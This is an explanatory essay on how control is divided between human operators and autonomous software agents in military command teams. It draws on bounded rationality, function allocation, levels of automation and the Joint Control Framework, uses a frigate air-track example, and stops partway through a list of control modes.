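# Dividing control between human operators and autonomous agents in military command teams

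## Command, control and the limits of people and machines

A military command team directs an operation. It consists of a commander and a staff who gather information, prepare plans and pass orders to units. These teams have long used machines to calculate and communicate. Some of their software can now also interpret a situation, propose a response and carry it out, so it is no longer obvious who in the team decides what. Working that out requires separating a few concepts that people confuse in ordinary speech and in much military writing.

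### Command and control

Armed forces usually use "command and control", or C2, as a single term, but it covers two activities. Command means setting an operation's purpose and limits and deciding how authority is allocated at the start. Control means steering the operation towards that purpose as conditions change.

A brigade commander exercises command by ordering a battalion to hold a bridge until nightfall so that a convoy can cross, forbidding artillery fire into the town on the far bank, and giving the battalion two reconnaissance drones. If enemy vehicles appear at a ford upstream that afternoon, sending a drone to look at them and moving a company to cover the ford is control, because these actions change how the battalion carries out the order but not its purpose. The battalion can react without asking because the order included the commander's intent, a statement of the purpose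 and desired end state within which subordinates choose their own methods.

A study for the UK government treats command and control (C2) as one adaptive system with organisational, technical and human elements. But separating command from control is useful once a staff includes machines, because it suggests what people might hand over and what they should keep. Norlander (2026), in *Cognitive Superiority*, takes the division from the researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann and holds that only humans command, while people and artificial agents both control.

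One reason Norlander gives for this is that creativity and anticipation remain distinctly human. That is hard to reconcile with the same paper's inclusion of anticipating future states among the central traits of agents. Responsibility is a stronger reason. Norlander counts it among the components of command, alongside competency, authority and understanding of the situation, and notes that criminal liability requires conscious intent as well as a physical act. A court can therefore hold a commander responsible for setting an unlawful purpose, but it cannot hold software responsible, however well the software anticipates.

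### Automation, autonomy and the human-autonomy team

Automation also differs from autonomy. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare an autopilot with an autonomous wingman. The autopilot makes sophisticated decisions about stability, but the pilot sets the heading and altitude, can easily check the result, and thinks of the device as part of the controls. The autonomous wingman is a drone that replaces the pilot's trusted human wingman on a dangerous mission. The pilot's life depends on both machines, but the pilot is uneasy only about the drone, which has to interpret threats the way the pilot does and help at the right moment.

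Lyons and colleagues describe automation as performing a narrow, well-defined task under conditions that a designer or operator set beforehand. This includes automation that starts itself when sensors show that an operator is overloaded, because someone chose the threshold and the response. An autonomous system makes decisions without human control, has some authority to direct its own actions, and can cope with situations its designers did not foresee. Lyons and colleagues concede that the boundary depends partly on who is judging, because all these machines run algorithms.

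Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on the definition used, as Schraagen shows in *Bounded Autonomy*, the closing chapter of a book on the responsible use of military AI. His example is Phalanx and Goalkeeper, gun systems that defend ships at close range and were developed in the 1970s without any AI. Once the crew has activated such a gun, it searches for, tracks and fires at whatever matches preset limits on features such as speed and angle of approach, including friendly objects. The gun is an autonomous weapon under the US Defense Department's definition, but not under the stricter framework of the human-factors researcher David Kaber. Kaber requires viability (the system can keep functioning in its environment), independence (it needs no help from others) and self-governance (it can define goals and form a strategy), and the gun lacks self-governance. NATO's definition requires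 "acquired knowledge" and "evolving situational awareness", so the gun qualifies only if pre-programmed specifications count as knowledge and a running model of the target counts as awareness.

It may help to treat autonomy as distinct from automation rather than as more of it. *AI in Future C2* (2023) places the two on separate dimensions: automation standardises and speeds up a decision process, while autonomy concerns the influence of the AI system. A staff could therefore automate much of its paperwork without giving away any decisions.

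For a command team, an autonomous agent can be defined simply as a system that chooses among actions towards an assigned goal without step-by-step instruction. It need not learn or invent purposes of its own. A human-autonomy team is at least one person and one such agent that depend on each other's work and serve a shared goal. The requirement of mutual dependence excludes most office software. *Exploring human‑autonomy teaming methods in challenging environments* (Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker, 2024) takes as its case fighter pilots and "loyal wingmen", uncrewed aircraft that accompany a crewed one, and discusses ways to design the coordination between the two.

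Human teams inside an organisation rarely choose their ultimate purpose, and Lyons and colleagues expect the same of teams with agents in them. The parent organisation sets the strategic objectives, and the team works on more immediate goals under them. An agent can therefore be a useful member without human-level judgement on every subject. Lyons and colleagues think teams with agents matter most in open-ended missions, where nobody can specify all the conditions in advance.

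Agents in a command post can do work that ranges roughly from watching to acting. An agent can maintain the picture, a current account of where forces are and what they seem to be doing, by merging reports and sensor data. It can also propose courses of action, the candidate plans from which a commander chooses. In *Beyond Linear Planning*, Liikola and Blomvall (2025) argue that agents should be brought into planning operations and campaigns because agents that combine automation with generative AI adapt better than planning methods that start from predefined scenarios. An agent with the authority to re-task units can, for instance, divert a drone from one search area to another when a report comes in.

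INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare*, a commentary from the US National Defense University, assigns persistent observation, prediction and decision support to AI, and judgement, strategic reasoning, ethical deliberation and accountable command to people. This division is sensible but aspirational. It leaves open how to handle cases that fall between the two roles, such as when an agent presents a prediction together with a plan and the commander has two minutes to accept it.

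### Bounded rationality

Two minutes is a limit on the commander, and the standard account of such limits comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who developed it in the 1940s and 1950s. Simon was arguing against a picture of choice then central to economics. In that picture, a decision-maker knows every available action *a*, every state of the world *s* that might obtain, the probability *p*(*s*) of each state, and the value *u*(*a*, *s*) of each outcome. The rational choice is the action with the largest expected value:

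Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*), summed over all states *s*.

Simon objected that nobody can do this for problems of any real size. In a 1957 passage that Schraagen quotes, he calls the mind's capacity "very small compared with the size of the problems" that objectively rational behaviour would require it to solve. A commander does not know where all the enemy's units are, let alone how likely they are to attack at dawn. Commanders are also limited in what they can compute, because working memory holds little and attention covers only a fraction of what is going on.

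Computation quickly becomes the obstacle. If a brigade has twelve units and each could go to any of five places, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, possible arrangements. A staff that assessed one every second, day and night, would need nearly eight years to get through them, even without considering how the enemy might respond.

According to Simon, people build a simplified model of the situation and behave sensibly within it. He replaced each assumption of the classical picture with something a person can manage. Decision-makers generate options one after another, since no complete list exists. They use rough estimates in place of known odds, or strategies that need no probabilities at all. They look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one, which Simon called satisficing. A satisficing commander might require a plan that holds the bridge until nightfall and keeps one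 company in reserve, consider plans in the order the staff thinks of them, and take the first that meets both conditions. A better plan may exist, but finding it could take the afternoon.

Bounded rationality is choosing sensibly with limited information, time and capacity to reason, so the choice may not be the best one. A commander who chooses this way has good reasons, unless the simplified model left out something that mattered. As a reason for bringing in agents, Liikola and Blomvall list the familiar ways in which human planning goes wrong: biased rules of thumb, mental overload, and errors that stem from incomplete situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next).

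### Why the idea fits machines

That reason is incomplete because agents have limits too, despite their computing speed. A computer that assesses a million arrangements a second finishes the twelve-unit problem in about four minutes. If the enemy also has twelve units and five places for each, the number of paired arrangements rises to about 6 × 10¹⁶, which would take the same computer some 1,900 years. Practical software avoids this by examining only the branches that look promising. Its answer then depends on the rule for choosing those branches, which puts the machine in much the position Simon described.

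The agent's model of the world is a second constraint. Norlander notes that the internal models of autonomous agents are often incomplete and need continuous updating, and cites Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 result that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. An agent cannot respond to something its model cannot represent, and if its categories are fixed, it will force new data into them. Suppose an agent classifies boats as "warship", "merchant" or "fishing", and the enemy starts laying mines from trawlers in bad weather. The agent may track every trawler perfectly and still report no threat, whereas a tired officer could lose count of the trawlers but still wonder why they were out in such weather.

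Much of an agent's model comes from its training data, and war is a poor source of such data. Schraagen quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that AI relies on large-scale data and stable collective judgements, which are both elusive in war. Opponents also have good reason to behave in ways that nobody has recorded. Engineers build and test a system for some range of weather, terrain, communications and enemy behaviour, and good performance inside that range is weak evidence about performance outside it. In Kaber's framework, an autonomous agent pushed past its intended design context becomes merely an automated one.

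Schraagen also repeats Kaber's 2018 judgement that no system was then autonomous beyond known and static environments. That judgement predates agents built on large language models and is now out of date as an assessment of what machines can do. Its claim that autonomy has boundaries still holds. A more general agent has wider design conditions, but they are often less visible because no engineer listed them.

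### Bounded autonomy

Schraagen argues explicitly that machines have only bounded autonomy, just as Simon held that people have only bounded rationality. Machines' capacity for viability, independence and self-governance is very limited compared with the variety of environments to which they would have to adapt. Schraagen relaxes Kaber's three requirements as Simon relaxed the economists' assumptions. A boundedly autonomous system keeps a limited set of functions going for a limited time, and it depends on parameters and mission constraints that people set beforehand. It pursues the mission's goals using what it learned in controlled training and a model that it updates as it goes. This account resolves the puzzle of the ship's gun, which has tighter bounds than some other systems.

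Schraagen distinguishes platform autonomy, a weapon's ability to select and engage targets on its own, from mission autonomy, which concerns what the system should do and within which constraints. Mission autonomy belongs to people, often hundreds of them, who work on design, testing and target planning. He concludes that these bounds make human control possible, because a commander can direct a system whose tasks, conditions and constraints people have set.

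The analogy is helpful, but it uses "bounded" for two kinds of limit. Simon's bounds are limits of capacity, meaning limits on what the mind can do. Some of Schraagen's are also limits of capacity, such as dependence on a simplified model. Others are limits of permission, such as the legal and ethical constraints on a weapon that might be technically able to operate outside them. A commander can widen a permission with one order, but widening a capacity takes new data, new engineering or a different machine. If an order gives an agent authority beyond its capacity, the agent will do the job badly. Bounded autonomy is the ability to act independently only within certain conditions, goals and parameters. In a command team it includes both kinds of limit, and a staff needs to know which kind it is dealing with.

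Another difficulty with the conclusion about human control is that most of the human influence Schraagen describes comes before the system starts, when people choose the mission, write the parameters and approve the plan. In the terms used for the bridge, that is largely command. Control means responding when the vehicles turn up at the ford, and well-chosen parameters do not settle who does that.

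### Control as the thing to allocate

*Hybrid Cognitive Capabilities in EDGE Operations* (Norlander, 2023) puts the question of how to divide control between people and agents at the centre of multi-domain command, the direction of operations that span several domains, such as land, air and cyberspace. (EDGE stands for emergent, dynamic, global and evolutionary.) The aim is to understand how a unit of people and agents reaches its goals and "how control, rather than functions, is allocated in the human-machine system". Norlander adds that people and agents both have bounded rationality, though different characteristics limit each, and that the allocation should depend on context and current goals. The statement also appears in Norlander's chapter *Cognitive Command of Human-Autonomy Systems in EDGE Capabilities*, in the conference proceedings *HCI International 2023*, edited by Stephanidis,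 Antona and colleagues (2023).

Function allocation, the older approach, assigns separate tasks to either the person or the machine. For example, the software tracks the vehicles and the officer moves the company. Control allocation sets who decides at each level, from overall purpose down to physical action, for a given time. At the ford, an agent might route the drones while the battalion commander decides whether the bridge still has priority over the ford. If the radio link fails, the agent might also decide for the next ten minutes which of the two sites the drones watch. The list of tasks stays the same, but the agent now holds a decision right, which is the recognised authority to make a particular kind of decision.

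Norlander argues for letting such rights move mainly because of speed. Conflicts that reach into the information domain can change character in fractions of a second, faster than people can respond, so agents without suitable decision rights will act too late. That is a drawback of keeping every decision with people, but it does not show that the agent's fast decision would be a good one. Here the difference between human and machine limits matters. Where the limits differ, one side can make up for the other, as when an agent keeps count of the trawlers and an officer wonders about the weather. The limits can also compound. An agent may leave something out of its plan because its model has no place for it, and the commander, short of time, may approve the plan without noticing the gap.

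Norlander offers no rule for telling these cases apart in advance. The 2023 paper is conceptual, and Norlander places its discussion of systems whose exact components did not yet exist in a "hypothetical zone". Norlander writes that the division of control should depend on context and goals, but does not specify how much either must change before control should pass between human operators and autonomous agents.

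## Dividing control by level instead of dividing tasks

Deciding when control should pass between a person and an agent requires a way to describe who holds it now. For most of the past 75 years, designers have relied on function allocation, which Norlander wants to replace with control allocation. Function allocation is more subtle than its critics often acknowledge, and the case for replacing it depends on where it fails.

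### Lists, levels and stages

The approach began with air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on what people should do in a future system. They concluded that people were better than the machines of the day at six things: detecting very faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for years and recalling what is relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at five: responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (which includes computation), and doing many things at once.

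Read literally, the list implies that each task should go to whichever side does it better. In a ship's operations room, a computer would work out whether two aircraft will cross paths, and an officer would judge whether a strange course means trouble.

Fitts and colleagues were more careful. They compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They thought people were poor monitors of automatic equipment, because long inactivity makes them inattentive, and proposed that machines should monitor people instead. For example, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They also advised that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide, so pilots would deal with icing and fuel while ground controllers planned the flow of traffic. This advice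 is already about decisions more than tasks, and it does not depend on who is more capable.

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea robots, found a plain choice between person and machine too coarse. A person and a computer can share a single decision in many ways, which they arranged on a scale of ten levels:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
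2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
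8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and determines whether to report.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined this in 2000 by dividing each task into four stages of information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The ship's computer might gather radar data with no human involvement, merge the data into a picture with almost none, suggest a label for each aircraft, and wait for the officer's approval before sending a warning. With all three tools, a designer can split a job into tasks, compare people and machines on each, and set how much of each stage to automate.

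### Where the division of tasks breaks down

Tasks in a command post depend on each other, so reassigning one creates new work. In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett distinguish taskwork, the activities that meet the team's goals, from the teamwork that coordinates them. Every division of taskwork requires its own teamwork. If an officer hands the labelling of aircraft to an agent, somebody must check the labels, correct the wrong ones and tell the agent about events such as an air show. A team member may also be able to perform each function separately but not all of them together. *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics* likewise criticises designers for nearly always analysing the strengths and weaknesses of people and machines individually.

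Automating one task also changes the people who do the rest. Sidney Dekker and David Woods reject the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can replace a person in a task without changing anything else. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reports Dekker's view that using a computer's strength "creates new human strengths and weaknesses", often ones that nobody anticipated. An officer who no longer labels routine traffic may lose the feel for what it looks like and so become worse at spotting unusual aircraft, which was the reason for keeping an officer. Fitts and colleagues had already warned in 1951 that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some of their skill in manual flying.

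The ten-level scale has a different flaw in that it combines several separate questions. Levels 2 to 6 mostly concern who chooses the action, but levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. Lundberg and Johansson (2020) point out in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous … control systems* that a machine higher up the scale is both more autonomous and less communicative, until it is a silent black box. Yet an agent could act alone and report everything it does. A designer also cannot tell from the scale who is responsible for the outcome, which is one of the criticisms in David Kaber's review of such schemes, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

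Setting a separate level for each of the four stages helps with some of this, but ten levels for each stage allow 10,000 settings for a single task, and the officer on watch has to remember which one applies. A more basic problem is that "selecting a decision" covers both choosing a radio frequency and choosing to treat an aircraft as an attacker. A designer could put both at level 5, where the computer acts if the person approves, and the description would not distinguish one kind of decision from the other.

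Finally, comparing people with machines requires data. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, recall that Fitts and colleagues had asked for a research programme to supply it. Price, reviewing allocation methods nearly 35 years later, found that they still assumed that large amounts of human performance data existed, calibrated to the conditions of each new design. For a team whose agents receive frequent software updates, the data on the agents would also go out of date quickly.

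### The defence of allocation

De Winter and Dodou are the list's strongest defenders. They cite a 1997 review in which practitioners still used the list, or some variant, more than any other allocation technique. They judge it as a scientific theory, by how well it explains the allocations engineers have already made, and conclude that it does well. Machines mostly get a function once they surpass people at it, and routine work goes first. Many newer models are more precise but apply only to narrow cases, and researchers have tried them only in the laboratory. De Winter and Dodou add that theories built on teamwork and complementarity do not specify whether to automate a function and are hard to refute.

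This is a good defence of the list as a description of how engineers usually divide tasks, but it is less help to a commander who is setting up a watch and wants to know which division to choose. The list's contents are also dated. De Winter and Dodou conceded in 2011 that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers, and software agents can now improvise procedures as well. A designer who applied the rule literally today would leave people with few tasks, and fewer over time. Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen "into the trap of trying to make a list".

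Dividing control by level is easier to defend than dividing tasks. In the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee argues that levels change over time, in response to the criticism that they are static. The committee adds that designers who implement automation have to make decisions about levels whether or not they like the scale.

Roth, Sushereba and Militello (2019) give the most practical reply in *Function Allocation Considerations in the Era of Human Autonomy Teaming*. They found that most documented projects had used a single method, and they recommend that designers combine four activities: analysing the demands of the operation, exploring alternative ways to distribute the work, examining how people and machines depend on each other in both routine and unexpected conditions, and weighing the options against each other. For the ship, this would mean sketching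 several divisions of the work, asking what happens under each when a radar fails, and deciding whether an arrangement that demands less of the officer's attention is worth a slower recovery. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) describes allocation as fundamentally the last of these activities, the exploration of trade-offs between options.

Ernst, Militello and Roth applied a method of this kind, along with modelling and simulation, to the US Army's Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft. They examined crewing concepts and function allocations for an attack mission.

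Roth and her co-authors keep function allocation but largely accept the objections to it. They treat lists and levels as one input among several, and they make analyzing interdependence, which critics accused designers of ignoring, a step in the design. Designers who follow the method still need a way to distinguish choosing a radio frequency from deciding that an aircraft is an attacker.

### Four activities of control

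Erik Hollnagel and David Woods start from control instead of tasks. They treat people and machines as one unit, a joint cognitive system, that must keep a situation under control. Their Extended Control Model describes the unit's work as four simultaneous activities.

In the convoy that needs the bridge, tracking means correcting small deviations to keep the lead truck in its lane and at a chosen speed. Regulating means setting the targets that tracking follows, as when the driver picks a new speed and path to pass a broken-down car. Monitoring means keeping the plan under review, for instance by checking whether the convoy is on schedule and whether the road ahead is still open. Targeting sets the overall goal and the standards for reaching it, such as crossing before nightfall and preferring the safe road to the fast one.

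The activities are nested, with each one setting aims for the one below it, but a problem in a lower activity can also disrupt those above. If the road ices over, keeping the truck straight may take all the driver's attention, so nobody checks the route, the convoy misses a turning, and it reaches the bridge after dark. Lundberg and Johansson value the model because an analyst can use it to trace a failure from a slip in tracking up to the loss of an overarching goal.

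A person or a machine can carry out any of the four. Cruise control takes over the tracking of speed but leaves regulating to the driver, and route-planning software takes over part of monitoring. On a task list "drive the truck" would be a single entry, or else it would break up into dozens of small functions with no indication of which ones govern the others. (Hollnagel's separate Contextual Control Model deals with how orderly control is, not with its levels.)

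### The Joint Control Framework

The Extended Control Model fits a driver at the wheel better than a supervisor whose automation does most of the steering. For the supervisor, engineers have often preferred Jens Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which describes a system from its physical parts up to its purpose. Lundberg and Johansson think real work usually falls between the two, and compare it to going down rapids in a canoe, where the paddler is partly in control and partly carried along. Their Joint Control Framework merges the two models with research on situation awareness and has six levels, numbered from the bottom.

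The top level, level 6 (frames), concerns what kind of situation the team is in. A fire can be something to put out, something to run from or a way to get rid of rubbish, and what the team does next depends on which of these it is. Level 5 (effects) is what the activity as a whole should achieve. Level 4 (values) contains criteria and trade-offs, such as safety over efficiency. Level 3 (generic plans) contains procedures that someone can work out before knowing the particulars. Level 2 (implementations) assigns actual resources and timing to a procedure. Level 1 (physical) consists of objects, their properties and physical actions.

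This framework splits the Extended Control Model's targeting level into effects and values and adds frames above them. The model's monitoring, regulating and tracking correspond to levels 3, 2 and 1. Adding frames matters for command teams. The agent that tracked every trawler and missed the minelaying had no fault at the lower levels, but it lacked a frame in which a trawler could be a warship.

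The levels also describe how far an agent's autonomy extends. Software with a script for one movement is competent at level 2. If its script adapts to a variety of circumstances, it is competent at level 3. People may want to step in at any level, even when the agent could manage alone. They might tell it that a flight is an emergency transport (level 6), change its goal (5), change its priorities (4), choose a different type of plan (3), alter how it carries out the plan (2) or take away some of its equipment (1).

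Lundberg and Johansson then mark three kinds of point at which people, machines and the process they are controlling meet. The operator can receive information about the process at a perception point, decide what to do at a decision point, and affect the process at an action point. Each point has a level, which depends on what the information or control represents. A lever that sets a vehicle's speed is an action point at level 1, while an identical lever that sets how the automation balances two goals is at level 4.

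Their prototype for managing drone traffic over a city shows why this is useful. The operator sees congestion as a heat map and can set a limit on it, and the automation then refuses take-off to some drones. Perception, decision and action are all at level 4, so the operator has the right information and control for the decision. Without the heat map, the operator would have to infer congestion from the positions of individual drones. Setting a limit also saves the operator from picking drones to ground one by one and guessing how that would affect congestion.

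Lundberg and Johansson use a notation called the Score to show how an episode unfolds. It has six parallel lines, one per level, like a musical stave, with time running from left to right. An analyst first maps the ongoing processes and who is controlling them, then works out the levels at which people and machines interact, and finally places the points on the lines.

They applied it to a landing clearance in a control-tower simulator. The controller reads an aircraft's position and call sign on the radar (perception, level 1) and recognises that it is ready to land (decision, level 6). The controller then reads the wind (level 1), decides whether the landing can go ahead as planned (level 3) and passes the wind reading to the pilot. Finally, the controller looks along the runway (level 1), decides that it is clear and gives permission to land. Nearly all the perception is at the lowest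 level while several decisions are near the top, so the controller needs skill to connect them.

Automation at a high level reverses the problem, because a supervisor who receives a finished judgement, such as "congestion is acceptable", may have to work downwards to find out what it is based on. The Score also shows the controller's tactics. A decision made after the perception is feedback, and one made before it, based on what the controller expects, is feedforward.

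### An officer, an agent and an unexpected aircraft

Suppose a frigate is patrolling near a civil air corridor. Its watch officer and a software agent share the work of sorting air tracks, which are the computer's running records of detected aircraft. At 14:00 there are forty tracks, and all of them look ordinary. At 14:03 a new track appears that looks unusual. The table classifies each decision by Lundberg and Johansson's levels.

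| Level | Decision | Who decides at 14:00 | Who decides about the new track at 14:03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Frames | Is this normal traffic, an emergency or an attack? | Officer | Officer |
| 5 Effects | What must the watch achieve? (Protect the ship and keep civil flights safe) | Commander, in standing orders | Commander, in standing orders |
| 4 Values | How many false alarms are worth one missed threat? | Officer, within those orders | Officer, within those orders |
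| 3 Generic plans | Which standard procedure suits this type of track? | Agent | Officer |
| 2 Implementations | Which radar and radio should handle this track, and when? | Agent | Agent |
| 1 Physical | Measure height and speed, transmit a message | Agent | Agent |

The new aircraft is outside the corridor and descending through 2,000 feet. It has no flight plan and no transponder signal, the automatic reply that identifies an airliner. It is twelve nautical miles away and heading for the ship at 140 knots, so it will arrive in about five minutes.

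On the Score, the agent has a perception point at level 1, where it reads height and speed, and a decision point at level 3, where it looks for a procedure. None fits, because its procedures cover only airliners that match a flight plan, known military aircraft, and light aircraft with working transponders. The agent alerts the officer and lists the conditions that the track fails to meet. The officer now chooses the procedure for this track, while the agent goes on choosing procedures for the other forty. This is an adaptive division because the system starts the change.

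The officer reads the alert (level 3) and then looks at the track itself (level 1). The descent is slow and the course wanders. The officer decides that this is probably a civil aircraft in trouble (level 6) and orders the distress procedure (level 3). The agent picks a radio and the emergency frequency (level 2) and transmits (level 1). At 14:04:30 the pilot answers and reports an electrical fault. The officer labels the aircraft as civil and returns the track to the agent.

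A task list would leave out most of this episode, because "the agent classifies tracks and the officer handles exceptions" is true before, during and after it. The ten-level scale correctly shows the agent dropping from about level 7 to about level 3 for one track, but it leaves out the officer's decisive step, which was to see the aircraft as a possible casualty instead of a possible attacker.

The handover worked because the alert included a reason that the officer could use. In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose a design for such handovers. The person and the automation work in parallel at different levels. For example, the person handles goals while the automation handles plans. When the automation's autonomy degrades, it requests the person's input and presents the information in a form that suits them, because a sudden demand to take over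 is stressful.

### When the machine controls the person

So far the person has been in control, even when the agent does most of the work. Lundberg and Johansson point out that an agent can also control the person, as when an aircraft's ground proximity warning tells the pilot to "pull up". The pilot has no real alternative to obeying, so for those seconds the warning system controls the pilot.

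The same can happen on the frigate if the new aircraft is a jet at 480 knots. It covers the twelve miles in 90 seconds, exactly the time the officer needed to get an answer from the pilot. If the agent labels the jet as hostile and requests permission to fire with twenty seconds left, the officer formally holds the decision but has time for only one perception point, the agent's own label. The agent has in effect chosen the frame, and the officer supplies a physical action at the end of the agent's plan.

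A reversal like this is not always a mistake, because a pilot who stopped to check the warning might hit the ground. It becomes dangerous when the watch bill still lists the officer as the person who decides, because the officer then has the decision right but not the actual control. An analyst can look for this on the Score by checking whether a person's decision point has any perception point that does not depend on the machine's conclusion, and whether the person has enough time to use it.

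In a milder version, the machine only monitors. In the tower episode, software could treat the landing clearance as a sign that the controller should already have checked the runway. It could then check its record of what the controller inspected, compare this with its own sensor data, and keep monitoring the runway until the aircraft has landed. This is very close to the proposal by Fitts and colleagues that machines should monitor people. Lundberg and Johansson caution that the software may not be able to infer what a controller is doing from eye movements, because different procedures can look alike.

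### Control abstraction and interdependence

In *Applying control abstraction to the design of human–agent teams*, Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2020) also arrange control by level, but they look only at the inputs the operator has to give. Their Level of Human Control Abstraction has five steps, which can be illustrated with an uncrewed aircraft. Under direct control, the operator's joysticks set the exact position of the control surfaces. Under augmented control, the operator commands pitch and roll, and software moves the surfaces. Under parametric control, the operator sets values such as height and airspeed, as with an autopilot. Under goal-oriented control, the operator gives a goal, such as landing at a certain place. Under mission-capable control, the operator specifies the mission before take-off and need not intervene again.

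A vehicle that mixes levels is classified by the most detailed input it takes from its operator. A car on cruise control is still under direct control, because the driver has to steer, which demands constant attention. Many of the existing systems that the researchers classified can operate at more than one level. The researchers suggest that coarser control takes less of the operator's attention, so operators who can choose their level could trade precision for time to think about other things.

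The scheme is easier to apply than the Joint Control Framework, but it covers less. It deals with steering vehicles, not with judging whether an aircraft is a casualty or an attacker. It also counts operators' inputs but not what they have to watch. An officer who gives a drone a single goal but distrusts it enough to watch every turn is using goal-oriented control, yet saves very little attention. On the Score, that officer's perception points would appear at level 1, showing how closely the officer is monitoring the drone.

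Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues take a more radical view in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. They object that function allocation, supervisory control, adaptive automation and several other approaches all use levels of autonomy to decide which tasks go to people and which to machines. They would instead start from interdependence, the ways in which team members rely on each other during joint work, and they call the resulting approach coactive design.

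In coactive design, designers ask, for each part of the work, who could do it and who else could help. They then work out what each party must be able to observe about the other, predict about it and direct it to do. On the frigate, the agent may be able to label light aircraft alone, but the officer can still help by telling it that a flying club holds a race on Sundays. The agent's display therefore has to show which tracks the agent is unsure of, and the officer needs a way to enter the information about the race. A designer who simply allocated labelling to the agent would have no reason to build either feature.

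That makes interdependence a good starting point for designing displays and communications, but a less convincing replacement for allocation. Two people and an agent may all contribute to identifying the jet, but only one of them can have the authority to fire, and a military organisation has to decide in advance which one. De Winter and Dodou quote the researcher Gavan Lintern, who says more bluntly that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon function allocation. A command team can combine the two approaches fairly well by using interdependence to work out who needs what from whom, and control levels to record who decides.

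### Description without prediction

A commander cannot use any of these frameworks to predict which division of control will perform best. An analyst could draw an accurate score for a frigate on which the officer chooses every procedure, and an equally accurate one for a frigate on which the agent does. To choose between them, the commander would need information that the notation does not include: how often the agent picks the wrong procedure, how long the officer takes, how many tracks arrive at once and how much harm each kind of error does.

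Lundberg and Johansson acknowledge that their framework has had little testing. When they published it, nobody had used it in a completed design cycle, and they had not measured how difficult or time-consuming it was compared with other frameworks. They chose their two episodes, from a simulator and a design concept, to illustrate the method. Johnson, Miller and colleagues classified real systems, which shows that their categories fit existing designs but not that operators do better when they can switch between levels.

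Assigning a decision to a level also takes judgement. "Treat this aircraft as a casualty" looks like a frame, but an analyst could reasonably call it the choice of a generic plan. Lundberg and Johansson did not test whether separate analysts would produce the same score. When analysts have this much freedom, they can fit almost any episode to the six levels. De Winter and Dodou's complaint that theories of teamwork are hard to refute therefore applies to control levels too.

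The framework could still yield testable predictions. If a gap between the level of the information and the level of the decision makes people work harder, an officer who sees only heights and speeds should take longer to recognise an emergency than one whose display also shows how the track departs from normal traffic. The difference should grow with the number of tracks. Lundberg and Johansson's notation marks where such gaps occur, but their paper reports no measurements of the extra effort.

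## How context and goals change who holds control

A commander can record who decides at each of Lundberg and Johansson's six levels of control, but the record is accurate only until the situation changes. Researchers have named several conditions that should shift control between people and agents: the time available, how predictable events are, whether communications work, how busy people are, how much is at stake, and whether the team still has the right goal. They agree less about who should have the authority to shift it.

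### Conditions that move control

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why armed forces want machines that act without a person steering them, all of which move control towards the agent. The radio link may fail, or an enemy may jam it. Events may move too fast for an operator, as when a hypersonic missile approaches. There may also be more machines than the available operators can handle.

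High stakes shift control towards people. In *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) consider filtering information a good candidate for automation, but think that choosing an action with important consequences usually requires human oversight. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, similarly reserves the highest-impact decisions for people. Unpredictability also favours human control, at least where people understand the new situation better than the agent does.

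A change of goal is harder to deal with, because the agent may be performing perfectly when it happens. Björn Johansson, Erik Hollnagel and Åsa Granlund give the example of a forest fire in a paper for the *21st European Annual Conference on Human Decision Making and Control*, edited by Johnson (2002). At first the aim is to put the fire out, so the fire service dumps as much water on it as possible. If the wind turns, the aim may become protecting people, and the right action is to evacuate them. An agent that kept routing water tankers efficiently would then be pursuing the wrong goal, but operators would see no reason to step in from its performance figures.

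These conditions often arrive together. A surprise attack on the battalion's bridge would be fast, unfamiliar and dangerous, and the enemy might jam the radios as well. Speed and jamming are reasons to give the agent control, but novelty and danger are reasons to give it to the commander. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) recommend deeper human involvement when risk is high and more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short. This advice is reasonable for each condition separately, but it gives the commander no guidance for an attack that is both high-risk and fast.

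### Time, competence and the quality of control

Handing a decision to a person helps only if the person is in a fit state to make it. Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model, published in 1993, distinguishes four modes, from the most orderly to the least:

- In **strategic** control, people look at the whole situation and plan for long-term goals. The commander at the bridge considers what the enemy will do after the convoy has crossed.
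- In **tactical** control, they plan a short way ahead using known rules and procedures. The commander applies the standard drill for a threat to the flank.
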